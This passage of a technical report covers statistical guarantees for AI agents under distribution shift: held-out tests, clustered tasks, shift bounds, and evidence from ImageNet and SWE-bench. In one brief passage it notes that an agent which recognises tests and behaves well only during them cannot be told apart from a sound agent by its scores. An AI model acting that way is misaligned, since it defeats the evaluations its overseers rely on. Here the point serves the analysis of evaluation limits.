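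The database domain, where the model writes SQL queries, also shows the effect of the loss range. Training used a reward of 1 for a correct result, 0 for a wrong one and −1 for a malformed answer, so B = 2 and every margin doubles. For this reward, Zhu and colleagues report a guarantee of 0.56 against a measured 0.64. That gap of 0.08 is close to the 0.074 that Theorem 1 gives by itself. Including the subsample term should widen the gap to about 0.12 and lower the guarantee to about 0.52.

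### What a held-out test would have given

The published settings imply that most of the "training set" was never used in training, though the paper doesn't check this. Each of the two training stages ran for 200 steps with 64 prompts per step, so together they used at most 25,600 prompts, or 5.6% of the mathematics prompts. Even if Zhu and colleagues had used fresh prompts in both stages for each of the three learning rates they tried, the total would be at most 76,800, or 17%.

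The random subsample of 4,096 prompts was thus already close to a held-out test. On average, no more than about 230 of its prompts would have appeared in the two final training runs. Dropping those leaves some 3,870 prompts that the student had never met, and for them the fixed-system formula gives

sqrt( ln(1/0.05) / (2 × 3,870) ) = 0.020

This margin is less than a fifth of the published 0.109. If the number of rounding levels was also chosen using scores on the same prompts, a union bound over the ten options raises the margin to 0.026.

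A held-out test doesn't need a short description either, so the company could test the teacher and deploy it instead of the student. Compressing the teacher into the student lowered accuracy by 6 to 11 points in three of the four domains, in addition to the margin. A held-out test is again the better choice for the guarantee Zhu and colleagues want before deployment. Their bound is more interesting for showing that a change of under 8,000 bits can carry most of what the teacher learned.

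### Tasks that come in clusters

Each prompt counts as one sample only if the prompts are independent draws from the population the claim is about. Suppose the company sells its support agent to 40 shops and tests it on 25 tickets from each. It has 1,000 samples and a margin of 0.039 for a claim about future tickets from those same shops. It has 40 samples and a margin of 0.19 for a claim about shops that haven't signed up yet, because tickets from one shop share its products, refund policy and customers.

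Unequal clusters make this worse. If one shop supplies half the tickets and the other 39 share the rest equally, the average over tickets is about as uncertain as an average over four shops, and the margin is 0.62. Giving each shop's failure rate equal weight brings the margin back to 0.19, but the result describes the average shop rather than the average ticket.

The database queries in Zhu and colleagues' experiment have this structure. The 2,544,390 tasks share 16,583 databases, about 153 tasks to each. The published margin of 0.060 is appropriate for new questions about the same databases. A company that wants to use the model on its own database needs a claim about new databases, so n is 16,583. Even if every database had the same number of tasks, the prompt error's margin would be

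sqrt( 5,558 / (2 × 16,583) ) = 0.41

before adding the other two terms. This calculation, like the held-out one, uses the paper's settings but isn't a result from the paper.

Holding out whole databases would again give a much smaller margin. If the tasks were spread evenly and the two final training runs drew 25,600 of them at random, about 3,500 databases would have supplied no training prompts. Testing the finished model on those databases, with one average score per database, would give a margin of about 0.021.

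## Why the guarantee covers only the distribution that was sampled

Every Hoeffding bound applies only to the population that supplied the scored tasks, a restriction that comes from one line of the proof. Holding out whole databases instead of single queries therefore changes which population the bound applies to.

### The line that uses P

Hoeffding's lemma requires each shortfall D_i = L_P − X_i, the expected loss minus the loss on task i, to have mean zero. This holds because task i was drawn from P, and the proof uses P nowhere else.

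Suppose the tasks come from Q, but we still define D_i as L_P − X_i. D_i then has mean L_P − L_Q, which is usually not zero, so the lemma no longer applies because it requires a mean of zero. We can repair the proof by defining D_i as L_Q − X_i, but the result is then a bound on L_Q. If we sample from P and deploy on Q, the bound on L_P still holds, but it doesn't bound L_Q.

The support agent that failed 80 of 1,000 tickets had a ceiling of 11.9% on its failure rate. If a new product pushes that rate up to 30%, the ceiling is still valid, but only for tickets like last month's. *An introduction to domain adaptation and transfer learning* (Kouw and Loog, 2018) gives a medical example. A hospital buys a new MRI scanner, and its images differ from those of other scanners because of its calibration, vendor and settings. A system trained on the other scanners' images then performs poorly on the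 new scanner's images, however thoroughly the hospital tested it on the others.

### Tasks from several distributions

Hoeffding's inequality needs independent tasks, but they don't all have to come from the same distribution. Let task i come from its own distribution P_i, and let μ_i be the agent's expected loss there. The shortfall μ_i − X_i has mean zero by definition, so the lemma applies to each task separately and the proof goes through as before:

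Pr[ (μ_1 + … + μ_n)/n − L_S ≥ ε ] ≤ e^(−2nε²/B²)

The margin is unchanged, but the bound now limits the average of the separate means. This average is the expected loss on a task drawn from a mixture that gives the n distributions equal weight.

Suppose the company scores 100 random tickets from each month of a year, and the agent's failure rate climbs steadily from 2% in January to 24% in December as the products change. The average over the year is 13%. If the sample matches that average, the ceiling is 16.5%, which is correct for the year as a whole but far too low for December, let alone the following January. Shuffling the tickets before splitting them into training and test sets doesn't help, because every test ticket is then drawn from the same year-long mixture and the average still hides December's higher failure rate.

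### What "test data from the training distribution" means

The tasks must be held out, and they must also come from P. These two conditions are easy to confuse. A random split of one archive satisfies both, but any kind of task missing from the archive will be missing from both halves.

| Scored tasks | What they bound | Selection penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Training tasks from P | L_P | Yes |
| Held-out tasks from P | L_P | No |
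| Held-out tasks from Q | L_Q | No |

None of the three rows gives a bound for a third distribution. A company that tests on Danish tickets after training on English ones has a valid bound for Danish tickets, but not for German ones.

The third row leaves out the training distribution because a held-out test doesn't depend on it. The fixed-system formula would be the same whether the engineers had trained the agent on tickets, novels or nothing. The training distribution matters to the bound only when the bound uses the training loss. It strongly affects how well the agent performs, but that is a separate question from what the company can guarantee.

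### Two systems that a sample can't tell apart

Perhaps a cleverer formula could still get a ceiling on L_Q out of scores from P. Without further assumptions, no formula can.

Let f and g be two agents that behave identically on every task P can produce. Outside those tasks, f always succeeds and g always fails. For the support agent, g might be a copy of f with one extra line in its prompt, telling it to refuse every request about a product that goes on sale next month. Let Q consist entirely of tickets about that product. Then

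L_P(f) = L_P(g), but L_Q(f) = 0 and L_Q(g) = 1

Any method that turns scores on a sample from P into a ceiling on L_Q must return a ceiling of 1 for g with probability at least 1 − delta to be valid. Because f and g produce scores with the same distribution, the method must return 1 just as often for f. When delta is 0.05, its ceiling for f, the perfect agent, is therefore vacuous at least 95% of the time, however many tickets are sampled. Bahadur and Savage's argument about losses without a known range has the same structure, with a rare disaster in place of the new product.

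The argument also holds when P gives the new tickets a small positive probability. If one archive ticket in 100,000 mentions the product, a sample of 1,000 has a 99% chance of containing no such ticket, in which case f and g will again get identical scores.

This assumes that the company looks only at scores, since anyone who reads the two prompts will spot the extra line. With a fine-tuned model, the difference would be somewhere in billions of weights, where nobody can currently identify it reliably. An agent that recognises tests and behaves well only during them is also a g, so the difference need not be an accident.

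### Red pixels and grue emeralds

Most systems don't contain a line that makes them fail next month, so the pair f and g may look contrived. Aaronson, Lee and Li (2026), in *Sparsity and Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, describe a case where the bad system is about as simple as the good one. A neural network learns to tell photos of cats from photos of dogs, and in every training photo the top-left pixel happens to be red. Write x = 0 for a cat and 1 for a dog, and y = 0 for a red pixel and 1 for a yellow one. The network may have learned x, as intended, or it may have learned x XOR y, which is 1 when exactly one of the two is 1:

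| Photo | Answer of x | Answer of x XOR y |
|---|---|---|
| Cat, red pixel | Cat | Cat |
| Dog, red pixel | Dog | Dog |
| Cat, yellow pixel | Cat | Dog |
| Dog, yellow pixel | Dog | Cat |

The two rules agree on every photo with a red pixel and disagree on every photo with a yellow one. Nobody expects a real network to swap cats and dogs because of one pixel, but Aaronson and colleagues complain that the standard theorems can't explain why it doesn't do so.

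The philosopher Nelson Goodman posed a puzzle in 1946 about generalising from past examples. Call something *grue* if it is green until 1 January 2030 and blue after that. Every emerald examined so far was green, and therefore also grue, so the evidence supports both descriptions equally, but they predict different colours for 2030. In learning terms, all the examples come from before some date T, and the candidate rules are "emeralds are green" and "emeralds are green before T and blue afterwards".

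Goodman argued that whether grue is needlessly complicated depends on the vocabulary. If *bleen* means blue until 2030 and green afterwards, people who grew up with grue and bleen as basic words would have to define green as "grue until 2030 and bleen thereafter", and would find green contrived.

In the description-length bounds, a poor choice of code only loosens the upper bound on L_P. On tasks outside P, it can do more harm, because a learner that prefers short descriptions will return x under one code and x XOR y under another, though both rules score perfectly on the training photos. Aaronson and colleagues conclude that any explanation of success outside the training distribution must appeal to which rules the learning algorithm favours by default. They propose favouring rules that depend on few features.

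### Why unscored tasks from Q aren't enough

A company can often see the new tasks before anyone has scored the agent on them. Tickets about the new product arrive on the first day, even if reviewers take weeks to work through them. Ben-David, Luu and colleagues (2010), in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, asked whether this is enough to learn a good rule for Q. Their learner gets tasks from P with the correct answers and tasks from Q without them. They considered three assumptions that might make it succeed:

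1. The tasks from P and Q look alike, in the sense that the two distributions give similar weight to any set of tasks on which two candidate rules disagree.
2. Some single candidate rule has a low error on both P and Q.
3. The correct answer to any given task is the same under P and Q. This is called *covariate shift*, because only the mix of tasks changes.

Earlier work had shown that the first two assumptions together are sufficient. Ben-David and colleagues proved that covariate shift combined with either one of the others is not sufficient. In both cases, for any learner and any sample sizes, some problem meets the two assumptions, yet with probability at least 1/2 the learner's error on Q is at least 1/2, which is the expected error of guessing yes/no answers at random.

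Their simplest example puts tasks at evenly spaced points on a line. P picks only odd-numbered points, where the correct answer is always no, and Q picks only even-numbered points, where it is always yes. The candidate rules answer yes below some cut-off and no above it. With enough points, any stretch of the line has nearly the same probability under P and Q, so the two look alike, and each point's correct answer is fixed. Yet a rule that makes no mistakes on P gets almost every point in Q wrong.

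The proof uses a pair that the data can't separate, but here the pair consists of two possible truths. Let a and b be two ways of assigning correct answers, which agree on every task from P and disagree on every task from Q. The learner's data are the same under both, because it never sees an answer from Q. Whatever rule h it returns, each of h's answers on Q is right under one assignment and wrong under the other, so

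error on Q under a + error on Q under b = 1

At least one of the two errors is therefore 1/2 or more, whatever samples the learner receives. So under at least one of a and b, the learner's error is 1/2 or more at least half the time.

A common remedy is to give more weight to the tasks from P that most resemble those from Q. Ben-David and colleagues built two problems in which a learner receives identical data. With enough data, reweighting cuts the error on Q from 1 to almost 0 in the first problem, but raises it from 0 to almost 1 in the second. Covariate shift holds only in the first problem, and the learner cannot tell which problem it faces.

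These examples can matter in practice, because when there are far more possible tasks than sampled ones, the same task will rarely turn up in both samples. The learner then has little chance to compare answers across the two distributions, and covariate shift places no constraint on what it sees. Customer tickets are like this, because hardly any two have the same wording. Ben-David and Urner, in *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation*, later showed that even under very strong assumptions, the total number of tasks a learner needs grows without limit as the set of possible tasks grows. In some settings, though, most of the tasks it needs can be unscored ones from Q, which are easier to obtain.

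Redko, Morvant and colleagues (2020), in *A Survey on Domain Adaptation Theory*, list seven hardness results published between 2010 and 2019. Five of them include an impossibility result, and all five concern learners with no correct answers from Q. The other two allow some answers from Q, and concern estimation and the number of samples needed. For an agent, a correct answer from Q corresponds to a scored episode on a deployment task. A held-out test on such tasks bounds L_Q without any of the three assumptions.

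### ImageNet, sampled a second time

A distribution can change enough to affect accuracy even when people try to keep it the same. For *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built a new ImageNet test set that was meant to match the original. They took new images from the same website and a similar period, and gave annotators nearly the same instructions. The best model's accuracy fell from 82.9% on the original test set to 72.2% on the new one.

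Sampling error can't account for the drop. With 50,000 images in the original set and 10,000 in the new one, Hoeffding's margin for the difference between two samples is 1.3 percentage points at delta = 0.05, about an eighth of the drop. Years of tuning on the original images are unlikely to be the main cause, because later models, which researchers had more time to fit to those images, lost slightly less accuracy than earlier ones. Each extra point of accuracy on the old set went with about 1.1 points on the new one. Recht and colleagues admit that tuning could still have contributed equally to every model's drop. Ruling that out would require a second random sample from the original pool, kept hidden for years, and they knew of none.

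Their most direct evidence for a shift comes from three versions of the new test set, all chosen from one pool of correctly labelled photos. The versions differed in how many annotators had to agree that a photo showed the object in question:

| Rule for choosing the new images | Average share of annotators who agreed | Average change in accuracy, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Match the pattern of agreement in the original set | 0.73 | −11.8 |
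| Take images with agreement of at least 0.7 | 0.85 | −3.2 |
| Take the images with the highest agreement | 0.93 | +2.1 |

The models and the old test set are the same in every row, so overfitting to the old images can't explain the 14-point spread between the first and last rows. A data-cleaning detail that few people would think to report changed accuracy by about ten times the sampling margin.

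Even the first row was a looser match than it looked. In *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) point out that Recht and colleagues had estimated each photo's agreement score from only about ten annotators. Most photos in the new pool were harder to recognise than those in ImageNet, so a high score was more often due to chance for a new photo than for an original one. They compare this to flipping fair coins ten times each and keeping those that land heads every time. The kept coins have the same record as two-headed coins, but about half will land tails on the next flip. With forty annotators per photo, average agreement was 85.2% for the original images and 80.7% for the new ones. After correcting for this bias, they estimated that only 3.6 points of an 11.7-point drop in accuracy remained unexplained.

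The correction makes the models look less brittle, but the old bound still doesn't hold for the new images. Most of the drop in accuracy came from a difference between the old and new image distributions, which a careful team introduced while trying to match them and didn't detect in its own data.

### Coding agents on newer tasks

Language-model agents have had a similar but less controlled test. The SWE-bench benchmark consists of real bug reports from public software projects, and an agent solves a task if its fix passes the project's own tests. Its most widely used part, SWE-bench Verified, has 500 hand-checked tasks from 12 projects. In *SWE-bench Goes Live!*, Zhang, He and colleagues (2025) collected 1,319 newer tasks from 93 projects and ran the same agent, with the same model and settings, on both benchmarks. It solved 43.2% of the Verified tasks and less than half that share of the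 new ones. Even if they had used only the new benchmark's 300-task subset, Hoeffding's margin for the difference would be about 9 percentage points, and the gap was more than 21.

New projects explain little of this. The agent solved 23.0% of the new tasks from projects that SWE-bench already covered, and 18.9% from other projects. Zhang and colleagues suspect that models have overfitted to SWE-bench. But they built the new benchmark with an automated pipeline instead of by hand, so its tasks may be harder. The comparison can't separate these two explanations.

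Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, changed only the appearance of the tasks. They reworded the bug reports, renamed files and functions, reordered the code within files, and rewrote the code near each bug without changing what it did. The share of Verified tasks solved fell by 6.0 to 14.4 points across four models, and renaming lowered it more than any other single change. On tasks created after the models' release, the same changes made the agents work longer but didn't lower their success rate. This suggests that the changes hadn't made the tasks much harder, and that the agents had been relying on names and layouts they remembered.

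Memory played a large part. Given little more than a task's identifier and pieces of the bug report, each model could recall details it hadn't been shown for more than 65% of the Verified tasks. Because of this contamination, a ceiling computed from these tasks might be false even for P. The renaming result would be a problem even without contamination. Every task in the published benchmark uses its project's usual names, just as every training photo had a red pixel, so scoring more tasks of the same kind would not have shown how much the agents depended on those names.

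## How much a change of distribution adds to the bound

A sample from P puts no limit on L_Q unless the company also knows something about how Q differs from P. The simplest thing to know is how far apart the two distributions are. The bound depends on how this is measured. For the same agent and the same change in its tickets, one measure gives a ceiling of 82% and another gives 10%.

### The total variation bound

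The *total variation distance* is the largest difference between the probabilities that P and Q give to the same event:

TV(P, Q) = max over events A of ( Q(A) − P(A) )

The total variation distance between P and Q is 0 when the distributions are identical and 1 when they have no task in common. The event whose probability differs most between P and Q is the set of all tasks that are more likely under Q than under P, so the distance is also the sum of Q(t) − P(t) over those tasks.

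Shift the loss scale so that losses run from 0 to B, which changes L_P and L_Q by the same amount. Then

L_Q − L_P = sum over t of ( Q(t) − P(t) ) × loss(h, t)

Tasks that are rarer under Q can't increase this sum. Every other task adds at most B × (Q(t) − P(t)), so

L_Q ≤ L_P + B × TV(P, Q)

If an agent scored pass/fail has an expected loss of at most 0.02 under P, and the distance between P and Q is 0.1, then its expected loss under Q is at most 0.12.

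The agent reaches this limit when it has the highest possible loss on the tasks that Q favours and the lowest on those that P favours. Suppose refund disputes rise from 2% to 12% of tickets, and the agent fails all of them and nothing else. The distance is 0.1, and the failure rate rises by the same amount, from 2% to 12%. If the extra tickets were about delivery times, which the agent handles perfectly, the distance could be the same but the failure rate would fall slightly. The distance depends only on how the mix of tickets changes, so the bound has to cover the case where the agent fails the extra ones.

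Hoeffding's margin comes on top. For the support agent with an observed loss of 0.08, delta = 0.05 and a distance of 0.1:

| Scored tickets from P | Sampling margin | Shift term | Ceiling on L_Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.039 | 0.100 | 0.219 |
| 100,000 | 0.004 | 0.100 | 0.184 |
| Unlimited | 0 | 0.100 | 0.180 |

More data from P shrinks the sampling margin but does not change the shift term. With more than about 150 tickets, the shift term is larger than the sampling margin.

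Because B multiplies the distance, a tiny shift can add a lot to the bound when losses are large. If the worst loss is a million kroner, a distance of 0.0001 adds 100 kroner per ticket. One ticket in 10,000 can account for all of that, and as with the leaked addresses, a sample of 1,000 would probably not include such a ticket.

### The density-ratio bound

Suppose the company limits the agent to business customers, who wrote a fifth of the archive's tickets. Q is then P restricted to that fifth. The other tickets have probability 0.8 under P and 0 under Q, so the total variation distance is 0.8. With L_P = 0.02, the total variation bound is 0.02 + 0.8 = 0.82.

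The total variation bound is far too pessimistic here because it does not use the fact that L_P is only 0.02. An agent could reach the bound only by failing every business ticket, and its expected loss under P would then be at least 0.2.

The *density ratio* Q(t)/P(t) is how many times likelier a task is under Q than under P. If it never exceeds w, and losses are never negative, then

L_Q = sum over t of Q(t) × loss(h, t) ≤ sum over t of w × P(t) × loss(h, t) = w × L_P

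Each business ticket is five times as likely as before, so w = 5 and the ceiling is 0.10. The agent's loss reaches this ceiling if all its failures are on business tickets. The formula doesn't contain B, but the company still needs a known range to bound L_P from a sample.

The ratio multiplies the sampling margin as well as the observed loss. With Hoeffding's inequality, keeping the same margin for Q takes w² = 25 times as many tickets. The exact binomial bound requires a smaller increase if the agent never fails in testing. In that case, 299 tickets are enough to bound the failure rate at 1% under P, and about 1,500 are enough under Q.

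With L_P = 0.02, the two bounds compare as follows:

| Change in the tickets | Distance | Largest ratio | Total variation ceiling | Density-ratio ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Business customers only | 0.8 | 5 | 0.82 | 0.10 |
| Refund disputes rise from 2% to 12% | 0.1 | 6 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| 1% of tickets concern a new product | 0.01 | Infinite | 0.03 | None |

A few tickets with an extreme ratio can ruin the density-ratio bound. Mansour, Mohri and Rostamizadeh (2012), in *Multiple Source Adaptation and the Rényi Divergence*, prove a family of bounds that use averages of the ratio instead of its maximum. The simplest to compute uses the mean ratio r under Q:

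L_Q ≤ sqrt( r × B × L_P )

Suppose business customers write 99% of next month's tickets, and private customers with a recalled kettle write the other 1%. The kettle customers wrote only one in 10,000 of the archive tickets. The largest ratio of a group's share of next month's tickets to its share of the archive is therefore 100, which makes the density-ratio bound vacuous. The mean ratio over next month's tickets is only 5.9, which gives a ceiling of 0.34.

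For this example, it's better to apply each bound where it works well. For any w of at least 1, the reasoning behind the two bounds also gives

L_Q ≤ w × L_P + B × ( sum of Q(t) − w × P(t) over the tasks where this is positive )

Setting w = 1 gives the total variation bound, and setting w to the largest ratio makes the sum zero. With w = 4.95, the business tickets contribute 0.099 and the kettle tickets about 0.01, so the upper bound is about 0.11.

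None of these formulas can give a much lower bound without further assumptions. Mansour and colleagues take an agent with a given failure rate, multiply the probability of every task it fails by the same factor, and scale down the probabilities of the other tasks. The agent's loss on the resulting distribution comes close to their bound.

### When the correct answers change

So far P and Q have been distributions over whole tasks, including whatever determines the correct outcome. If the company cuts its refund period from 30 days to 14, an agent that still approves refunds after 20 days is now wrong. But customers may write exactly the same tickets as before, in which case comparing only the text of the tickets would show no shift.

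Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, give a bound for yes/no rules that separates these two kinds of change. In this report's terms it is

L_Q ≤ L_P + 2 × TV(inputs under P, inputs under Q) + (share of tasks whose correct answer changed)

The company can measure that share under either P or Q and use the smaller value. The factor of 2 comes from their definition of distance, and the derivation above shows that the bound holds without that factor. If the mix of tickets shifts by 0.1 and the new refund period changes the answer on 5% of them, an expected loss of 0.02 can rise to 0.17.

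In the university slides *Lecture 2*, Tian (2024) calls the two parts *covariate shift* and *posterior drift*. Both appear twice in Tian's bound because it compares a learned rule with the best available rule for Q, and has to relate each rule's loss under one distribution to its loss under the other. Only the term for learning from a finite sample shrinks as the sample grows.

### The Ben-David bound

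Ben-David and colleagues objected that total variation cannot be estimated accurately from samples of arbitrary distributions, and that it counts differences between distributions that are irrelevant to the candidate rules. They therefore replaced it with a distance that depends on the set H of candidate rules.

Any two rules in H disagree on some share of the tasks from P and some share of the tasks from Q. Let D be the largest difference between those two shares over all pairs of rules in H. D is never larger than the total variation distance between P and Q, because D is taken over only the events "these two rules disagree".

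Now let h* be the rule in H with the smallest value of L_P + L_Q, and call that smallest value the *joint error*, J. If h is wrong on a task from Q, then either h* is wrong too or the two rules disagree, so

L_Q(h) ≤ L_Q(h*) + Pr_Q[h and h* disagree]

Under P, the same pair disagrees at most D less often than under Q. Two yes/no rules can disagree only where at least one of them is wrong, so their disagreement rate under P is at most L_P(h) + L_P(h*). Putting these together gives

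L_Q(h) ≤ L_P(h) + D + J

The company can estimate D from unscored tasks. It labels the tasks from P with 0 and those from Q with 1, and trains a classifier to tell them apart. If the best classifier is right a fraction a of the time, with both groups weighted equally, the estimate of D is 2a − 1. An accuracy of 55% gives 0.10, and 95% gives 0.90. With m unscored tasks from each distribution and a VC dimension of d for H, the full bound is

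L_Q(h) ≤ L_P(h) + (estimate of D) + 4 × sqrt( ( 2d × ln(2m) + ln(2/delta) ) / m ) + J

| Term | What it covers | What the company needs |
|---|---|---|
| L_P(h) | The rule's loss where it was tested | Scored tasks from P |
| Estimate of D | Difference in the inputs, as far as rules in H can detect it | Unscored tasks from P and Q |
| Square root | Sampling error in that estimate | More unscored tasks |
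| J | Whether any rule in H does well on both | Scored tasks from P and Q |

The square-root term is large even for simple rules. With d = 10 and delta = 0.05, it is 0.57 for 10,000 unscored tasks and 0.07 for a million. The factor of 4 could be reduced to 2, because the published lemma behind this term bounds a quantity twice as large as D. For a set of rules as rich as all the settings of a language model's weights, the term is vacuous with either factor.

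Estimating D also requires the best classifier of the right kind. Ben-David and colleagues acknowledge that finding this classifier is computationally intractable for most sets of rules, and they use approximations. A weaker classifier makes D look too small, which can make the bound false. Redko and colleagues illustrate how D depends on H with two overlapping samples that a linear classifier fails to separate but a curved one separates fairly well.

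J cannot be estimated from unscored tasks, however many there are. After the change in refund policy, the tickets look the same and the estimate of D is near zero. But on the 5% of tickets that the change affects, any rule is wrong under either the old policy or the new one, so J is at least 0.05. For a spam filter moved to a new user's mailbox, J is small only if users largely agree about what counts as spam, as Ben-David and colleagues assume in their example.

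J can also make the bound needlessly loose. Redko and colleagues describe the extreme case where H contains a single rule. D is then zero and J is L_P + L_Q, so the bound on L_Q becomes L_Q + 2 × L_P, which is true but useless. Wang and Mao (2024), in *On f-Divergence Principled Domain Adaptation*, note that J can be very pessimistic when the correct answers change. They propose replacing it with the error that one distribution's correct answers would make on the other, but this also requires knowing the correct answers under Q.

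### The yellow pixel again

Aaronson and colleagues object that D can reach its maximum even when the shift is trivial, as when the top-left pixel of the cat and dog photos is red in training and yellow in testing. Suppose H contains the rule "answer dog if the pixel is yellow, otherwise cat" and the rule "always answer cat". They agree on every training photo and disagree on every test photo, so D = 1 and the bound is vacuous. The total variation distance is also 1, and the density ratio is infinite.

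They consider the requirement of a small D far too strong, and write that the cases people care about in practice virtually never meet it. Their alternative compares P and Q only on the features that determine the correct answer or that the learned rule uses. If the network ignores the top-left pixel and the correct answer doesn't depend on it, the comparison excludes that pixel. The remaining features have the same distribution in both sets of photos, so the expected loss is the same too.

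The features that the learned rule uses have to be included because the rule may depend on one that never varied in training, as x XOR y does. Aaronson and colleagues' theorem covers rules that use at most k of n features. The required number of training examples grows with k × ln(n), which is only about 138 for 10 features out of a million. But for a large network, someone has to show that the rule is this sparse, and they might overlook features that seem irrelevant, such as the file names the coding agents relied on.

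The theorem doesn't remove the joint error either. When no available rule is perfect, their guarantee still includes it.

### Small changes at every step

Small changes can add up when an agent acts over many steps. Suppose a ticket takes 50 steps, and at each step the agent gets a reply from a database whose contents have changed slightly. Given the same history, the distributions of the old and new replies are at most 0.01 apart. The agent has not changed, so its own choices add no further distance.

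We can imagine drawing the old and new replies together, in a way that makes them identical at least 99% of the time. Two episodes that have been identical so far then remain identical for another step with probability at least 0.99, and for all 50 steps with probability at least 0.99^50, or 0.605. The distance between whole episodes is at most the probability that they differ somewhere:

TV(whole episodes) ≤ 1 − 0.99^50 ≈ 0.395

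With L_P = 0.02, the upper bound on the failure rate is about 0.41. The failure rate can come close to this bound if 1% of replies contain an error message that the agent has never seen and that always makes it fail. Over 200 steps, the distance between the two distributions can reach 0.87.

If each step can lose between 0 and 1 and the episode's loss is their sum, B is 50, and the total variation bound adds as much as 19.7 wrong steps. But a reply can't affect the steps before it, so we can bound each step's loss separately, using only the distance accumulated up to that step. This lowers the total to 10.9, though for small changes the total still grows with the square of the episode's length.

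Density ratios multiply over steps. A ratio of at most 1.1 per step allows a ratio of 117 after 50 steps.

KL divergence gives a better result when the change is a slight adjustment to familiar replies. The derivation uses two tools from earlier sections. Put f = λ × (loss − L_P) into the change of measure from the PAC-Bayes proof, now with tasks in place of candidates, and apply Hoeffding's lemma:

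λ × (L_Q − L_P) ≤ KL(Q, P) + λ²B²/8

The best λ gives

L_Q ≤ L_P + B × sqrt( KL(Q, P) / 2 )

KL divergences add up over the steps of an episode, so the shift term grows only with the square root of the number of steps. Suppose a yes/no reply that used to be "yes" 50% of the time is now "yes" 51% of the time. The distance per step is 0.01, as before, but the KL divergence per step is only 0.0002. Over 50 steps, the KL divergence adds up to 0.01, and the shift term is 0.07 instead of 0.395. If the change introduces an error message that never occurred in training, the KL divergence is infinite and this bound gives no guarantee.

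Wang and Mao prove a related bound with an added joint error term and a KL term that measures only differences the candidate rules can detect. They note that the loss can be sub-Gaussian instead of bounded.

### What samples can reveal about a shift

Total variation is hard to estimate from samples. Suppose there are 10^1000 possible tickets. P and Q might both be spread evenly over all of them, or each might be spread evenly over a different half, with no visible pattern to the split. In either case, a thousand tickets drawn from each distribution would almost certainly contain no repeats, so the samples would look the same, although the distance is 0 in the first case and 1 in the second.

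Samples can still show that a distance is large. If a classifier trained on other data identifies the source of 1,000 fresh tickets from P and 1,000 from Q with 70% accuracy, its estimated probability of outputting Q is 0.4 higher for tickets from Q than for tickets from P. Hoeffding's margin for two samples of this size is 0.055, so the total variation distance is at least 0.345 with 95% confidence. A classifier that does no better than chance doesn't show that the distance is small, because another classifier might do better.

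The largest density ratio is no easier to estimate, since it can depend on one very rare task. A company sometimes knows these quantities because it controls the change. For example, if it restricts the agent to a fifth of its tickets, the largest ratio is 5. If at most 3% of its tickets come from a new market and the rest still follow P, the distance is at most 0.03.

Often, though, the company needs a bound before any tasks from Q exist. Poudel (2026), in *Regime-Arrival Uncertainty in Generalization Bounds under Distribution Shift*, studies a world that switches between a calm state and a crisis. If the tasks within each state keep the same distribution, only the mix can change, and the gap has an exact formula:

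L_Q − L_P = (crisis share under Q − crisis share under P) × (crisis loss − calm loss)

Suppose 5% of the archive's tickets were written during outages, and the agent fails 40% of those and 10% of the rest. If 25% of next month's tickets are written during outages, its failure rate rises by 6 percentage points (0.20 × 0.30). The company can measure both failure rates on the archive, so the only unknown is next month's share of outage tickets.

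Poudel tested whether the share of crisis days is predictable, using 25 years of daily prices for ten stock indices. Five kinds of model were trained on eight years of data to predict whether an index would rise or fall the next day, then tested on the following two years. For each of 84 such windows, Poudel calculated a penalty by multiplying the change in the share of crisis days by an estimate of D between calm and crisis days. The penalty had a rank correlation of 0.729 with the change in loss when calculated in hindsight from the true share of crisis days, but 0.084, which is indistinguishable from zero, when calculated from the training years alone.

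The first correlation is weaker evidence than it looks, because Poudel calculated the change in loss from terms in the formula. Both quantities therefore contain the same change in crisis share and would tend to rise together anyway. The failed forecast is more informative, because it shows that the training years gave no useful indication of how many crisis days would follow, even though calm and crisis days were easy to tell apart (estimated D of 0.93).

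If calm spells last 100 trading days on average and crises last 20, Poudel's formula for the effective sample size guarantees only the equivalent of about ten independent observations from eight years of daily prices. The 95% margin on the long-run share of crisis days is then about 42 percentage points. Poudel also proves that if the training data contain no crisis, some loss is unavoidable in the worst case, however many calm days the learner has seen. This loss is proportional to the probability of a crisis and to how much crises differ from calm periods.

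## Ways to obtain a bound for the deployment distribution

A company that can't predict which tickets it will receive can still get an upper bound on L_Q, but it needs information beyond the scores on a sample from P.

| Method | What goes in | What comes out | Assumption in place of a shared distribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score fresh tasks | A random sample from Q and a way to score it | An ordinary bound on L_Q | Q stays as it was when the company sampled it |
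| Reweight old tasks | Scored tasks from P and the density ratio of each | A bound on L_Q with a wider margin | The ratio is known and finite |
| Rely on a few features | A bound on L_P | The same bound on L_Q | The features that matter have the same joint distribution |
| Monitor and abstain | Verdicts on answers during use | A bound on the error rate among released answers | What was safe at the last check is still safe |

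### Scoring fresh tasks

The simplest method is to draw tasks from Q, run the finished agent on them and apply the fixed-system formula. A reviewer can check 150 random tickets about a new product in about 12 hours, which gives a margin of 0.10.

Zhu and colleagues state this result for language models that answer at random, as Theorem 2 of their paper on training with checkable answers. Suppose the model is final before anyone draws m prompts from Q, and it then writes r answers to each. With probability at least 1 − delta,

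L_Q(h) ≤ (average loss on the new prompts) + B × (1 + 1/sqrt(r)) × sqrt( ln(2/delta) / (2m) )

Their Theorem 1, which covers the prompts used in training, has the same form as the bound for Q but adds a selection penalty, the length of the model's description. The bound for Q doesn't need this penalty because the prompts from Q had no influence on the choice of model. Its proof can therefore apply Hoeffding's inequality to that one model, once for the error from sampling prompts and once for the error from sampling answers, without a union bound over candidates.

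With 4,096 prompts, 64 answers to each and delta = 0.05, the margin is 2.4 percentage points. The mathematics model's margin on its own training distribution was 10.9 points, so a model can have a tighter guarantee in a field it never trained on than in the one it did. But the theorem requires a program that can check answers in the new field.

Zhu and colleagues tested each of their four compressed models on the other three domains. Nine of the twelve resulting accuracy guarantees exceed the base model's measured accuracy in the same domain. The mathematics model transferred best, with guarantees above the base model's accuracy in all three other domains, by 25.9 points in general knowledge. Some of that gain may be formatting, because the checkers for mathematics and general knowledge both read the final answer from a marked box, which the mathematics model has learned to supply.

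The worst result was for the database model on mathematics, where its guaranteed accuracy was 4.0 points below the base model's measured accuracy. That gap includes the bound's margin. At delta = 0.05, the database model's measured accuracy was about 1.6 points below the base model's.

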